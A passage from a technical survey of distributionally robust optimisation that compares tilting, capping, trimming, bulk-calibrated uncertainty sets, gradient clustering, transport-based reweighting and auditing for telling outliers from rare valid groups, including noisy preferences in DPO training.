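With flipped labels, the uncapped results have standard deviations of 32 to 40 points, which suggests that training collapsed in some runs. The capped results vary by less than half a point. Kumar and colleagues attribute the capped method's results to the limit on outliers' weights. That can explain its lead over the uncapped method but not over ERM, because a flipped label with a high loss still gets at least as much weight as a correct one. The capped method also takes larger steps than ERM at the same learning rate, because its weights are never below 1 and it does not rescale them to average 1. This could explain the lead over ERM, and running ERM with a higher learning rate would test it.

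### Tilting the loss up or down

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, put pessimism and optimism on one scale. They minimise

(1/t) log E_P[exp(tℓ(θ; Z))],

where t is called the tilt. The gradient of this objective weights each example in proportion to exp(tℓ). A positive tilt gives the exponential weights of Kullback–Leibler DRO, and a tilt close to zero gives ERM. With a negative tilt, an example's weight falls as its loss rises, so the method is an optimistic one. Li (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, also relates the objective to CVaR, as a smooth approximation to the tail of the losses.

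Negative tilt limits an example's pull as well as its weight. With squared error r² and t = −1, the pull is proportional to r × exp(−r²), which peaks at an error of about 0.7. At an error of 3, it is less than a thousandth of the peak. Negative tilt also makes unbounded losses easier to analyse, because exp(tℓ) stays between 0 and 1 when the loss is non-negative. In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024) prove that if the loss has a finite second moment, the gap between the tilted training loss and the true expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. They also give guarantees for training data with outliers.

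A negative tilt also reduces the weight of rare groups. In the 1,000-point example, a tilt of −1 cuts the outliers' share of the weight from 2% to 0.02%, but it also halves the minority's share, from 10% to 5%. The method can also fit the wrong examples. For the earlier readings of eight 0s and two 10s, squared error with a tilt of −1 has one minimum near 0 and another near 10. A model that starts at 10 stays there because the 0s then have a loss of 100 and so get almost no weight.

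No single tilt can protect a minority and suppress outliers at once. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a negative tilt for regression with outliers and a positive one to find more members of a rare class. The paper also notes that the usual formula stops working when data arrive one at a time, because with a single example the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the ordinary loss.

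Users who know the groups can combine a negative tilt within each group with a positive tilt across groups. Li, Beirami and colleagues list handling outliers and fairness together as one use of tilting, and Kumar and colleagues describe a hierarchical version for data with group labels. In the earlier case where 20 outliers with the majority's label led Group DRO to train only on the majority, a tilt of −1 within each group reduces the majority's loss from 1.31 to 0.22 and leaves the minority's at 1. A positive tilt across groups then gives the minority more weight again.

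### Softer forms of pessimism

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry-Calibrated DRO*, trace DRO's excessive pessimism in regression to its focus on noisy examples. They reduce that focus by adding terms to the objective that use the geometry of the data, and report better results than conventional DRO. They also connect their objective to free energy in physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy, where entropy measures how evenly probability is spread. Ordinary Kullback–Leibler DRO illustrates the connection, because its exponential weights minimise free energy if we treat high loss as low energy and λ as the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the weight more evenly, which limits every outlier's share but also reduces the protection for small groups.

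Another approach replaces the single worst distribution with an average over many plausible ones. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, borrow it from the economic theory of smooth ambiguity aversion. They apply a convex function to the model's expected loss under each distribution before averaging, so higher losses get more weight but the worst one doesn't determine the result alone. If two equally plausible distributions give losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the worst case is 3. Using an exponential as the convex function and converting the result back to a loss gives about 2.4.

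The plausible distributions come from a Bayesian model centred on a mixture of the data and a prior guess. With 1,000 examples and a prior guess weighted as 100 examples, the data make up ten elevenths of the centre, so outliers that are 2% of the data are still 1.8% of the centre. Averaging over the distributions therefore does little by itself to reduce the influence of outliers. Bariletto and colleagues add an optimistic step that filters out poorly fitting examples during training.

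### Limiting where the worst case can go

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, deal with contamination after training. They assume clean training data, but a share ε of the cases in use may come from any distribution at all. The worst case puts this share wherever the loss is highest, so the worst-case loss is

(1 − ε) × average loss + ε × largest possible loss.

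If the loss has no upper limit, contamination can make the worst-case average loss infinite, which is why Nietert and colleagues limited the spread of their distributions. Chen, Berrett and colleagues instead limit the region in which contaminated cases may lie. Suppose clean readings follow a standard normal distribution and the model always predicts 0. If the loss is the absolute error, it averages about 0.8. If 2% of the readings are contaminated but must lie between −3 and 3, the worst-case average loss is only about 0.84.

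The method learns such a region, called the bulk, from the data:

1. Split the training data in two. Use the first part to define a score that says how far a point is from the centre, for example its distance in units that allow for the spread and correlation of the variables.
2. Compute the scores of the m points in the second part and choose a threshold high enough that the region B below it contains at least a share 1 − γ of the clean distribution, with confidence 1 − δ.
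3. Minimise (1 − ε) E_B[ℓ(θ; Z)] + ε sup over z ∈ B of ℓ(θ; z).

E_B is the average over a reference distribution restricted to B. The reference distribution can be the training data or a fitted model. When the loss is a common one and the region is an ellipsoid or a box, the supremum has a closed form, so standard software can solve the problem.

The threshold has to allow for sampling error. With m = 1,000 and γ = δ = 0.05, the margin is √(log(2/δ)/(2m)), or about 0.043, so the threshold is the 99.3rd percentile of the scores instead of the 95th. With fewer than 738 points in the second part, no threshold can give this guarantee.

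Cases outside B need a separate bound. If the loss has a finite second moment in use, they add at most the root mean squared loss times the square root of the probability of falling outside B. In the normal example, suppose 2% of the readings in use are 50 units away. The probability of falling outside B is at most 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.069 and the root mean squared loss is 7.1, so the bound is about 1.9. The distant readings actually add 1.0. A user could not compute this bound in advance because it depends on future contamination.

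The assumption of clean training data is essential. If 2% of the 1,000 scored points were distant outliers, they would have the 20 highest scores. A threshold at the 993rd-lowest score would fall among them, and the region would stretch far enough to include most of them.

### Tests of bulk-calibrated sets

Chen, Berrett and colleagues first simulated a newsvendor who orders five products. Each unit left over costs 3 and each unit short costs 8. Demand had heavy tails, and 0%, 10% or 20% of the test cases contained a sudden surge. With surges, the new method had the best trade-off between average cost and variability. Without surges, it could be too cautious at large ε, but at its best setting it did about as well as the best alternatives. The new method took 1.3 seconds per run, compared with 23.5 seconds for the outlier-robust Wasserstein method of Nietert and colleagues.

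In a second test, linear models trained on the eastern half of a set of Californian house prices predicted prices in the westernmost fifth. The average error was about $107,000 for the new method, $123,000 for Wasserstein DRO, $127,000 for ERM and $130,000 for CVaR. In the worst 2% of cases, the error was $239,000 for the new method and $277,000 for ERM. The new method used a fitted statistical model as its reference distribution, so some of the gain may come from that model rather than from the uncertainty set.

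The third test combined the method with Group DRO on CivilComments. The combined objective weights the worst mixture of groups by 1 − ε and the highest loss in the region by ε. All methods trained a linear classifier on the same simple text features, so their accuracy is lower than that of large language models. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among 16 combinations of identity and label.

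| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 23.0 |
| χ² DRO | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Group DRO, comments inside the region only | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| Group DRO plus supremum | 82.8 | 51.6 |

Removing comments outside the region made almost no difference to Group DRO, so the improvement comes from the supremum. But the region depends only on the text, so a mislabelled comment with ordinary wording lies inside it. In training, Chen, Berrett and colleagues approximate the supremum with a smooth maximum over each batch, so one wrong label with a very high loss could receive most of the weight ε. If ε = 0.1, the full weight would be ten times the 1% maximum that CVaR at α = 0.1 allows for any one of 1,000 examples.

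*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) limits how much loss the worst case can add, rather than where it can place probability. The uncertainty set contains only distributions whose expected loss exceeds a benchmark by at most the radius for every decision, so the worst-case loss obeys the same limit. Extending this guarantee to corrupted data requires a benchmark based on a loss estimate whose error stays bounded despite the outliers.

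### Noisy preferences in language models

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with the loss −log σ(margin). The margin measures how much more the model favours the preferred response over the other one than a reference model does. The logistic function σ turns the margin into a probability. If the annotator marked the wrong response, the pair tends to have a high loss.

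Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". It minimises

−β′ log E_P[exp(−ℓ/β′)],

which is a tilted loss with t = −1/β′. Despite its name, the method is optimistic, because it gives high-loss pairs less weight. For losses of 0.1 and 1.0, Wu and colleagues calculate weights of about 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1. At their default of β′ = 1 the weights are about 1.4 and 0.6.

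The same formula is pessimistic when applied to rewards, because it emphasises low values, which are bad for rewards but good for losses. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives −β log E[exp(−r/β)] as a worst-case value for an uncertain reward r. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and β = 1, the formula gives 0.57 instead of the average of 1.

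With β′ = 1, a pair's weight in Dr. DPO is proportional to the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. If training starts from the reference model, this probability is one half for every pair, so the first step is the same as in DPO. As the model learns the common preferences, pairs that contradict them lose weight. These would include sincere judgements from annotators with unusual tastes.

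Wu and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on about 170,000 dialogues and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the training pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the model agreed with the annotator. rDPO is an earlier method that corrects for an assumed rate of wrong labels.

| Pairs swapped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
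| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads by about the same margin without added errors as with them. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original data already contain wrong labels. They also asked GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with those the annotators had chosen. Dr. DPO's responses won 56.7% of the time with no labels swapped and 61.7% with 40% swapped. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so this comparison is weak evidence of robustness.

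*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a worst case only over the preferences. It argues that newer training methods keep replacing the prompts and responses, whereas human judgements stay inconsistent however many a developer collects. Suppose 80% of people in the data prefer the first response, and the worst case can shift this share by up to 10 percentage points. The most robust prediction for that pair is 70%. In this simple version, a doubtful pair makes the model less confident but does not reduce the weight on other pairs.

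### Bounded weights for groups and skills

Researchers also use DRO to balance kinds of data when training large language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained models to label messages between patients and medical staff with nine types of communication. The most common type had 930 annotations and the rarest had 26. Standard Group DRO updates group weights using the loss in each small batch, so a few messages can make a rare group's weight jump. STaR-DRO averages each group's loss over time and only raises the weights of groups that stay hard, up to a limit. It never lowers an easy group's weight below normal.

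Averaged over Llama models of four sizes, STaR-DRO's F1 score for label quality was 1.1 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than that of standard Group DRO. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found. On the three smaller models, standard Group DRO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging over time removes chance variation between batches, but it doesn't remove the effect of a wrong label, which is wrong in every batch where it appears. In a group of 26 examples, one such label is about 4% of the group's data.

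*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses DRO to divide training time between mathematics, programming and instruction following. In each domain, a small student model learns from a specialised teacher. The loss signal is the gap between their predictions, and the scheduler estimates this gap from a limited number of responses. Under ordinary Group DRO, when the programming gap temporarily rose to about 30 times its usual level, that domain's weight rose from 0.30 to 0.56. The weight then stayed high because each update multiplies the previous weight.

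Their method caps each new measurement at a fixed multiple or fraction of the recent median, and caps how much a domain's share can grow when the student falls behind its own best level. They tested the cap on measurements by injecting a single spike of 64 times the normal signal. The largest immediate change in the domain's share was 0.033 with the cap and 0.172 without it. After 40 steps, the remaining change was 0.002 with the cap and 0.027 without it.

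The student came first on five of six benchmarks. It solved 26.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 23.9% under ordinary Group DRO. Without the cap on measurements, it still solved 26.0% and did slightly better on one programming test, though these were single runs. The cap clearly stabilises the weights but has only a small effect on the final model. The cap also does not separate a lasting fault from real progress or decline, because a persistent change soon moves the median.

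### Capping compared with trimming

The table shows how exponential weights, a cap on the loss inside them and trimming divide the weight in the 1,000-point example.

| Weighting | Majority's share | Minority's share | Outliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no cap | 25% | 6% | 69% |
| Exponential, after trimming 2% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Capped exponential, τ = 1 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Exponential with a tilt of −1 | 95% | 5% | 0.02% |

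Trimming does best here, but only if the user guesses the right share to trim. Trimming only 1% leaves ten outliers, which take 52% of the weight, while trimming 12% removes the whole minority. Capped weights don't require this guess. Kumar and colleagues also object that Zhai and colleagues guard against a stronger adversary than most real datasets contain, and so waste data.

Capped weights also change smoothly during training, whereas under trimming a tiny change in loss can move an example across the cut-off and add or remove its gradient. With a cap inside the weight, an example the network has not yet learned, such as a waterbird on land, still contributes its gradient, so the network can learn from it.

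Capping each example's influence leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. Absolute error imposes such a cap because its gradient has the same size at any distance. If 98% of readings follow a standard normal distribution and 2% lie far above them, the estimate that minimises absolute error is the median, which is about 0.03 too high. With 10% outliers, it is about 0.14 too high. Trimming exactly the outliers would remove this bias.

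The user can also combine the two remedies. If the user trims 1% of the points in the 1,000-point example and then applies the capped weights with τ = 1, the ten remaining outliers get 1.4% of the weight instead of 52%.

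## Telling an outlier from a rare but valid case

Trimming and capping reduce the influence of examples that fit badly, whether or not they are wrong. A method can spare the valid ones only if it can distinguish them from outliers, and sometimes the training data provides no way to do this.

### Two clinics with identical records

Suppose clinics A and B each have records for 1,000 patients with the same age, weight and diagnosis. Both clinics recorded that 950 patients needed 10 mg of a drug and 50 needed 20 mg. At clinic A, every patient needed 10 mg, but a clerk mistyped 50 of the doses. At clinic B, all the records are correct, and the 50 patients needed 20 mg because they break the drug down quickly.

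A model has to recommend one dose for future patients, and the loss is the number of milligrams by which that dose misses a patient's need. At clinic A, the best dose is 10 mg. At clinic B, the dose with the lowest worst-group loss is 15 mg, which is 5 mg off for both groups. A dose of d mg, with d between 10 and 15, is d − 10 mg worse than the best at clinic A and 15 − d mg worse at clinic B. These two differences add up to 5 mg, and outside that range they add up to more. Because the two clinics have identical records, a rule that uses only the records has to give the same dose at both, so it is at least 2.5 mg worse than the best at one of them.

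CVaR with α = 0.05 gives 15 mg and DORO with ε = 0.05 gives 10 mg, so each is right at one clinic. More records in the same proportions would not change this. Loss curves, gradients or clusters would not help either, because they would also be the same at both clinics.

Adding detail to the records may not settle the question. Suppose all 50 patients carry a gene variant, and a faulty form at clinic A doubled the recorded dose for every carrier. The model can now set a separate dose for carriers, but the right dose is 10 mg at clinic A and 20 mg at clinic B. Because the records show 20 mg at both clinics, any rule based on them will miss the right dose by at least 5 mg at one clinic.

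Zhai and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for CVaR. Suppose the average squared loss on clean data is at most σ². A share ε of clean examples can then have losses as high as σ/√ε, which adds σ√ε to the average loss. A method given only contaminated data cannot distinguish such examples from outliers. For some distributions, its CVaR on clean data exceeds the lowest possible value by at least a constant times σ√ε. DORO's guarantee is of the same order, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

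Rare groups suffer most when an adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) shows that no algorithm can guarantee the best balance between accuracy and fairness against such an adversary, even with unlimited data. The unavoidable gap in fairness is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share of the population. An adversary who corrupts 1% of a dataset can change a tenth of the records in a group that makes up 10% of it, but half the records in a group that makes up 2%.

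Every method therefore needs a premise from outside the data.

| Method | Premise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CVaR | Every record is valid |
| DORO and other trimming | The records with the highest losses are errors |
| Negative tilt | The worse a record fits, the less it deserves trust |
| Wasserstein set with limited spread | Few valid records lie far from the centre |
| Robust mean estimation | No small share of the valid inputs moves their mean much |
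| Correction for known noise | The user knows how records go wrong, and how often |
| Group DRO | The user knows the groups, and most labels in each are right |

### When outliers outnumber a group

Knowing how common errors are can be enough to tell the two apart. If at most 3% of the 1,000 records are wrong, at least 20 of the 50 patients with a recorded dose of 20 mg really needed it, so the group is real. If every real group makes up at least 8% of patients, a cluster of 5% must consist of errors. This reasoning fails when errors could outnumber the members of the smallest group.

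*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai et al., 2024) studies how to find the centre of each group when outliers outnumber the smallest group. Suppose there are three real groups, the smallest of which makes up 2% of the data, and outliers make up 10%. An adversary can arrange the outliers into five copies of the smallest group, each in a different place. The data then contain six small clusters that look equally real, and a method that returns only three centres may miss the genuine one.

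Their solution is to return a longer list. In this example, the list needs at least 3 + 0.10/0.02 = 8 centres to be sure of including all the real ones. When the groups are far enough apart, Dmitriev and colleagues' algorithm keeps the number of extra centres on that order, and the user only has to supply a lower limit on the size of a real group.

For the two clinics, the list would contain both 10 mg and 20 mg. The list would be correct at both, but someone would still have to find out whether any patient needs 20 mg. The list helps because a person can investigate eight candidate groups much more easily than thousands of separate records.

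### High losses and erratic losses

DORO assumes that outliers have higher losses than minority examples, but this assumption is easy to violate, as Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*. Systematic mislabelling of one group can even give the mislabelled examples lower losses than the correctly labelled ones. Suppose an annotator judges birds partly by their background and marks 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land as landbirds. A network that relies on the background will fit these 40 wrong labels well. The 16 correctly labelled waterbirds on land will have some of the highest losses, so trimming removes them and keeps the errors.

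Changes in loss during training might offer another clue. A method could assume that mislabelled examples have erratic losses, while rare but valid ones have losses that stay high. This could help with random errors, but the annotator's errors follow a rule that the network can learn, so the losses on those mislabelled examples would fall steadily.

The premise also fails for valid cases that nobody could have predicted. Suppose two defendants have identical features and are both recorded as having reoffended, but one of the records is a typing error. The model has the same loss on both at every step of training, so no analysis of the losses can tell them apart.

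### Clusters and isolated points

Zeng and colleagues rely on a different premise, that members of a group resemble each other while outliers are scattered. Their method, GRASP, looks for groups in the gradients of the loss. For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, an example's gradient is

(p − y) × (x, 1),

where p is the predicted probability of label 1, y is the recorded label and x is the list of inputs. If y = 1 and p = 0.98, the inputs shrink to 2% of their size, so examples that the model fits well gather near zero. If p = 0.1, they keep 90% of their size. Poorly fitted examples therefore stay apart, in positions that depend on their inputs.

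GRASP trains a model with ERM and computes these gradients. It then clusters them within each class, treating dense regions as groups and isolated points as outliers. GRASP discards the outliers and trains a new model with Group DRO on the inferred groups.

Zeng and colleagues used an index to measure how well the inferred groups matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and a random grouping scores about 0. On the waterbird data, GRASP scored 0.75 both with and without added outliers, while the same clustering applied to the original features scored 0.04. On synthetic data with 5% of labels flipped, GRASP's worst-group accuracy was 80%, compared with 60% for DORO and 53% for ERM. On COMPAS, GRASP's worst-group accuracy was 47.4%, barely above the 47.1% of the other two. None of the three methods used group labels, even to choose settings.

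The synthetic test suits the premise well. Each cluster has 100 points, of which only about five have a flipped label, so the errors cannot form a dense group as large as a real one. The waterbird test is harder, because flipping 2% of the labels mislabels about 70 landbirds on land as waterbirds, more than the 56 real waterbirds on land. GRASP may have merged the two groups. This would barely change the index, which depends mainly on the large groups.

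Errors with a common cause, such as one annotator's habit or one faulty scanner, can form a tight cluster of their own. A valid case can also be isolated. If a dataset contains a single patient with a rare disease, GRASP may discard that patient as an outlier.

### Comparing examples with a clean reference

A small set of reliable examples adds information missing from the training data. Jo and colleagues use such a set as the reference in POTER, a method that weights training examples by how well they match it. To protect small groups, they usually build the reference from validation images of the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land.

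For each class, POTER finds the way to move the training distribution onto the reference with the smallest total squared distance. This is the same calculation as in the Wasserstein distance, except that the distances are squared. It also gives each training example a score f, which measures how much the total would rise if that example had slightly more weight. The score is high if the example is far from the reference or in an overcrowded region. POTER then weights each example in proportion to exp(−f/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights less equal. It also balances the classes and limits the largest weights.

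Suppose a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird". POTER compares it with real waterbirds on land. The bird looks different from them even though the background matches, so the example gets a large distance and little weight. The loss does not affect this. The distances come from the features of a network trained on other images, so wrong labels in the training set cannot distort them.

Jo and colleagues compared POTER with a method that corrects labels using each example's nearest neighbours. They flipped labels either throughout the waterbird data or only in its two minority groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

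| Labels flipped | Neighbour correction | POTER |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all labels | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| 30% of all labels | 68.9 | 85.3 |
| 10% of minority labels | 88.1 | 90.0 |
| 30% of minority labels | 72.6 | 86.4 |
| 60% of minority labels | 7.5 | 78.3 |

With flips throughout the data, both methods did better than Group DRO. In the last row of the table, 60% of the labels in the two minority groups are flipped. These groups contain only 240 images, so the flips change just 3% of the labels in the dataset. But most labels in these groups are then wrong, so a vote among an image's neighbours tends to give the wrong class. From the training data alone, one would conclude that a waterbird on land is more likely to be a landbird. POTER avoids this mistake because its reference labels are correct.

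The results on other datasets are less clear. When 30% of all labels in CelebA were flipped, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 78.2%, against 77.8% for an older method based on predictive uncertainty. On CivilComments with the same noise, POTER did no better than AFR.

The waterbird reference set is also generous, with 599 images. These include 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set contains. Anyone with these images could train on them directly. Still, POTER reached 89.8% on the unflipped training data with only about 60 reference images. It reached 82.5% when Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels, so about 60% of the reference images labelled as waterbirds actually showed landbirds.

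Measuring each training image's distance to the reference images is not enough. When Jo and colleagues replaced POTER's transport-based scores with distances to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Many training images can be close to the same few reference images, and distance alone gives them all a high weight. Transport makes them share a limited amount of reference mass.

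The premise fails if the reference lacks a group. If the reference had no waterbirds on land, genuine examples in the training data would be far from every reference waterbird, and POTER would reduce their weight as if they were errors. Jo and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Auditing a small sample

Sometimes contaminated records look normal in every respect. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) addresses this case by combining a rough score for every record with an exact audit of a small random sample. The score s, which could come from a classifier, is an estimate between 0 and 1 of whether a record is valid. The audit gives the true value v, which is 1 for a valid record and 0 otherwise.

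Suppose we want the total of some quantity h over the valid records. With N records, of which m are in the audit, the corrected total is

Σ sⱼhⱼ + (N/m) × Σ over audited records of (vⱼ − sⱼ)hⱼ.

To count the valid records, set h = 1. Suppose the scores of 1,000 records add up to 900. In a random audit of 100 of these records, the scores add up to 90 but only 85 records are valid. The correction is 10 × (85 − 90) = −50, so the estimate is 850. Averaged over all possible audits, the estimate equals the true total however poor the scores are. Poor scores only make the estimate vary more from one audit to the next.

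Gligić and Farahi apply this correction to the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions by the average similarity of pairs of examples. They call the result CC-MMD and train models to match the corrected distribution rather than the contaminated one.

In their most relevant test, Gligić and Farahi predicted the strength of concrete after 28 days of curing. The contaminating samples had cured for at most seven days and were weaker on average, but their ingredients and strengths were in the normal range. The researchers removed curing time from the inputs and audited 20% of the training data. When 60% of the data were contaminated, the mean squared error on clean test samples was 0.58 for CC-MMD, 0.76 for ordinary squared-error training and 0.77 for the Huber loss. Tukey's biweight, which ignores very large errors, did worse, at about 0.95. Losses designed to resist extreme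 values do not help much when the contaminated samples have moderate errors.

These comparisons are with other methods that train on all the data. A user could also train only on the audited records that turned out to be valid. In a simulated regression with clustered outliers, CC-MMD had a 35% smaller error in the coefficients than this simpler approach. In a test with generated images of digits, CC-MMD was better only up to 50% contamination.

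Concrete that has cured for a week is real, and it would belong in the data if the user wanted to predict early strength. An audit therefore also depends on which population the user decides the model is for. Auditors can also make the same mistake as the annotator and confirm the wrong labels if they judge birds by the background.

An audit can easily settle the question of the two clinics. A random sample of 100 patients has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the 50 with a recorded dose of 20 mg, and a blood test on that patient would show how quickly the drug breaks down. If only five of the 1,000 patients had that recorded dose, about 59% of audits would miss all five. For very rare cases, checking the suspicious records directly is more efficient. The formula above then needs adjusting, because it assumes that every record is equally likely to be audited.

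### Who gets trimmed?

Trimming may remove the people DRO is meant to protect, and this could go unnoticed. In CelebA, 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, or about 0.85%. Zhai and colleagues trimmed 1% in several of their experiments, equivalent to about 1,628 images, enough to remove the whole group. An ERM model misclassifies about half of the blond men, so many of them have high losses. If the final model got them all wrong, average accuracy on similar data would fall by less than a percentage point. The DORO risk would not reveal the problem either, because it excludes the trimmed examples' losses.

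Trimming raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, so Zhai and colleagues can reply that it cannot have harmed the worst group overall. With α fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as they increased ε, peaking at ε = 0.005. One would expect this pattern if light trimming removes mostly noise and heavier trimming starts to remove valid examples. Outliers left in the data also take weight from small groups.

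This is a good defence of trimming on CelebA, but it relies on group labels to measure the result. DORO's intended users don't have these labels for the whole dataset, and a value of ε that helps the worst group in one dataset may trim away the worst group in another.

A practical check is to compare each group's share of the trimmed examples with its share of the whole dataset. This needs group labels only for a random sample of each. In the earlier set of 1,000 examples, DORO with ε = 0.05 drops the 20 mislabelled examples and 30 minority examples, so the minority makes up 10% of the data but 60% of what DORO removes. Because DORO chooses again at every step, the user should record how often it drops each example. Dropping an example occasionally matters little, but one that is dropped every time has no direct influence on the model.

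Trimming more of one group's records is not necessarily unfair, because a good method should remove more records from a group that annotators mislabel more often. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the trimmed records and estimate what share of each group's valid examples the method discards. In the example, that share is 30% for the minority and zero for the majority. The COMPAS data include race and sex, so researchers could run the same check on the 1,000 cases that Zhai and colleagues deleted.

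## What protection against one problem costs in the other

Trimming discards the highest losses, while the worst-case objective gives them more weight, so more protection against outliers tends to mean less against distribution shift. Zhai and colleagues proved limits on how much outliers can reduce DORO's worst-case performance. Their experiments also show that results depend heavily on the settings, which are hard to choose without group labels.

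### How the cost grows with contamination

The theorems assume that extreme losses are rare on clean data. In symbols, E[ℓ^(2k)] is at most σ^(2k) for some k. With k = 1 this limits the average squared loss, and a larger k requires thinner tails. If a model minimises the DORO risk exactly, its worst-case loss on clean data exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the order of

- σ × ε^(1 − 1/(2k)) / α for CVaR;
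- σ × ε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)) for χ², times a factor that depends on the radius.

The table gives the part that depends on ε, for 1% contamination.

| Limit on clean losses | CVaR | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.10 | no guarantee |
| k = 2 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| k = 4 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Bounded losses (k → ∞) | 0.01 | 0.10 |

At k = 2 and α = 0.1, the bounds with all constants included are about 0.42σ for CVaR and 3.8σ for χ² with the radius of 40.5 that Zhai and colleagues use. With a radius of 4.5, the smallest that covers every group making up a tenth of the data, the χ² bound is about 1.6σ. Each bound is measured against its own method's worst case, and the larger χ² ball has the higher one. But the χ² bound also improves more slowly as the data get cleaner. Cutting contamination from 4% to 1% divides the CVaR bound by about 2.8 and the χ² bound by only 1.4.

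### Where the exponents come from

DORO selects the part of the training data with the lowest worst-case loss. The selected part and the clean distribution each leave out at most a share ε of the data, so the total variation distance between them is at most δ = ε/(1 − ε). The proof then bounds how much higher the worst-case loss can be on the clean distribution than on the selected part, given that distance.

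The average of a non-negative loss is the area under the curve that gives, for each value u, the probability of a loss above u. At any u, the curves for the two distributions differ by at most δ. For large u there is a better limit, because the moment condition keeps the probability of a clean loss above u below (σ/u)^(2k). Using the first limit up to some value M and the second beyond it, the clean average can exceed the other by at most

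Mδ + σ^(2k) / ((2k − 1)M^(2k − 1)).

The best choice is M = σδ^(−1/(2k)), which makes the sum of order σδ^(1 − 1/(2k)). The same argument works for the average excess over a threshold, which CVaR divides by α. The χ² formula instead contains the square root of the average squared excess. That average can differ by order σ²δ^(1 − 1/k), and taking the square root halves the exponent of δ. At k = 1 the exponent is zero, so cleaner data would not improve the bound.

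This gap also bounds the excess risk, because a model's DORO risk is at most its worst-case loss on clean data and at least that loss minus the gap.

The earlier limit for CVaR, that no method can beat DORO's rate by more than a constant factor, also holds for larger k and for χ². Suppose a user has to choose between two models. The first has no loss on 99% of the data and a loss of 3.16 on the other 1%. The second has a loss of 0.158 on every example. Both satisfy the moment condition with k = 2 and σ = 1. At α = 0.1, the second model's CVaR is 0.158 whether or not the 1% are outliers. The first model's CVaR is 0 if they are outliers and 0.316 if they are valid. The user sees the same data in both cases, so whichever model they choose, its CVaR will be 0.158 higher than the other's in one of them. For χ² with a radius of 4.5, the same construction with a constant loss of 0.49 gives a difference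 of 0.49 in the χ² objective.

Nietert and colleagues object that the moment condition has to hold for every candidate model. The excess-risk theorem requires it only for the fitted model, but nobody knows beforehand which model that will be. In the earlier regression example, where clean data satisfy y = x, a line with slope θ has a root mean squared error of |1 − θ|. If the user allows slopes as low as −20, σ has to be 21, even though the best line has no error.

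### A loose guarantee for the worst group

Users care about groups more than about the worst case itself. For a smallest group with a share α of the clean population, Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's average loss is at most

max{ 3 × DORO risk, 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) / α },

where σ² is a limit on the average squared loss. CVaR on clean data exceeds the DORO risk by at most 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α. If the worst group's loss is above the second term, this gap can hide at most two thirds of it, so the DORO risk is at least a third of it.

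At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 3.0σ. But a group with a tenth of the population cannot have an average loss above σ/√0.1, or about 3.2σ, because its squared losses alone would then push the population's average squared loss over the assumed limit. The theorem therefore adds almost nothing to its assumption here. Its second term is below this ceiling only when the fraction of outliers is less than about a ninth of the smallest group's share of the population.

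CelebA is far outside that range. With 0.5% noise and a smallest group that makes up 0.85% of the data, the second term is about 25σ, while the assumption alone limits the group's loss to about 11σ. The theorem shows that a low DORO risk protects groups when contamination is very rare, but it cannot explain DORO's results on this dataset.

### Trimming too much

The earlier training set of 1,000 examples has 880 majority examples with a loss of 0.2, 100 minority examples with a loss of 1, and 20 outliers with a loss of 5. The table shows the effect of increasing ε in DORO with α = 0.1 while the model stays the same.

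| ε | DORO risk | Minority's share of weight | Outliers' share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
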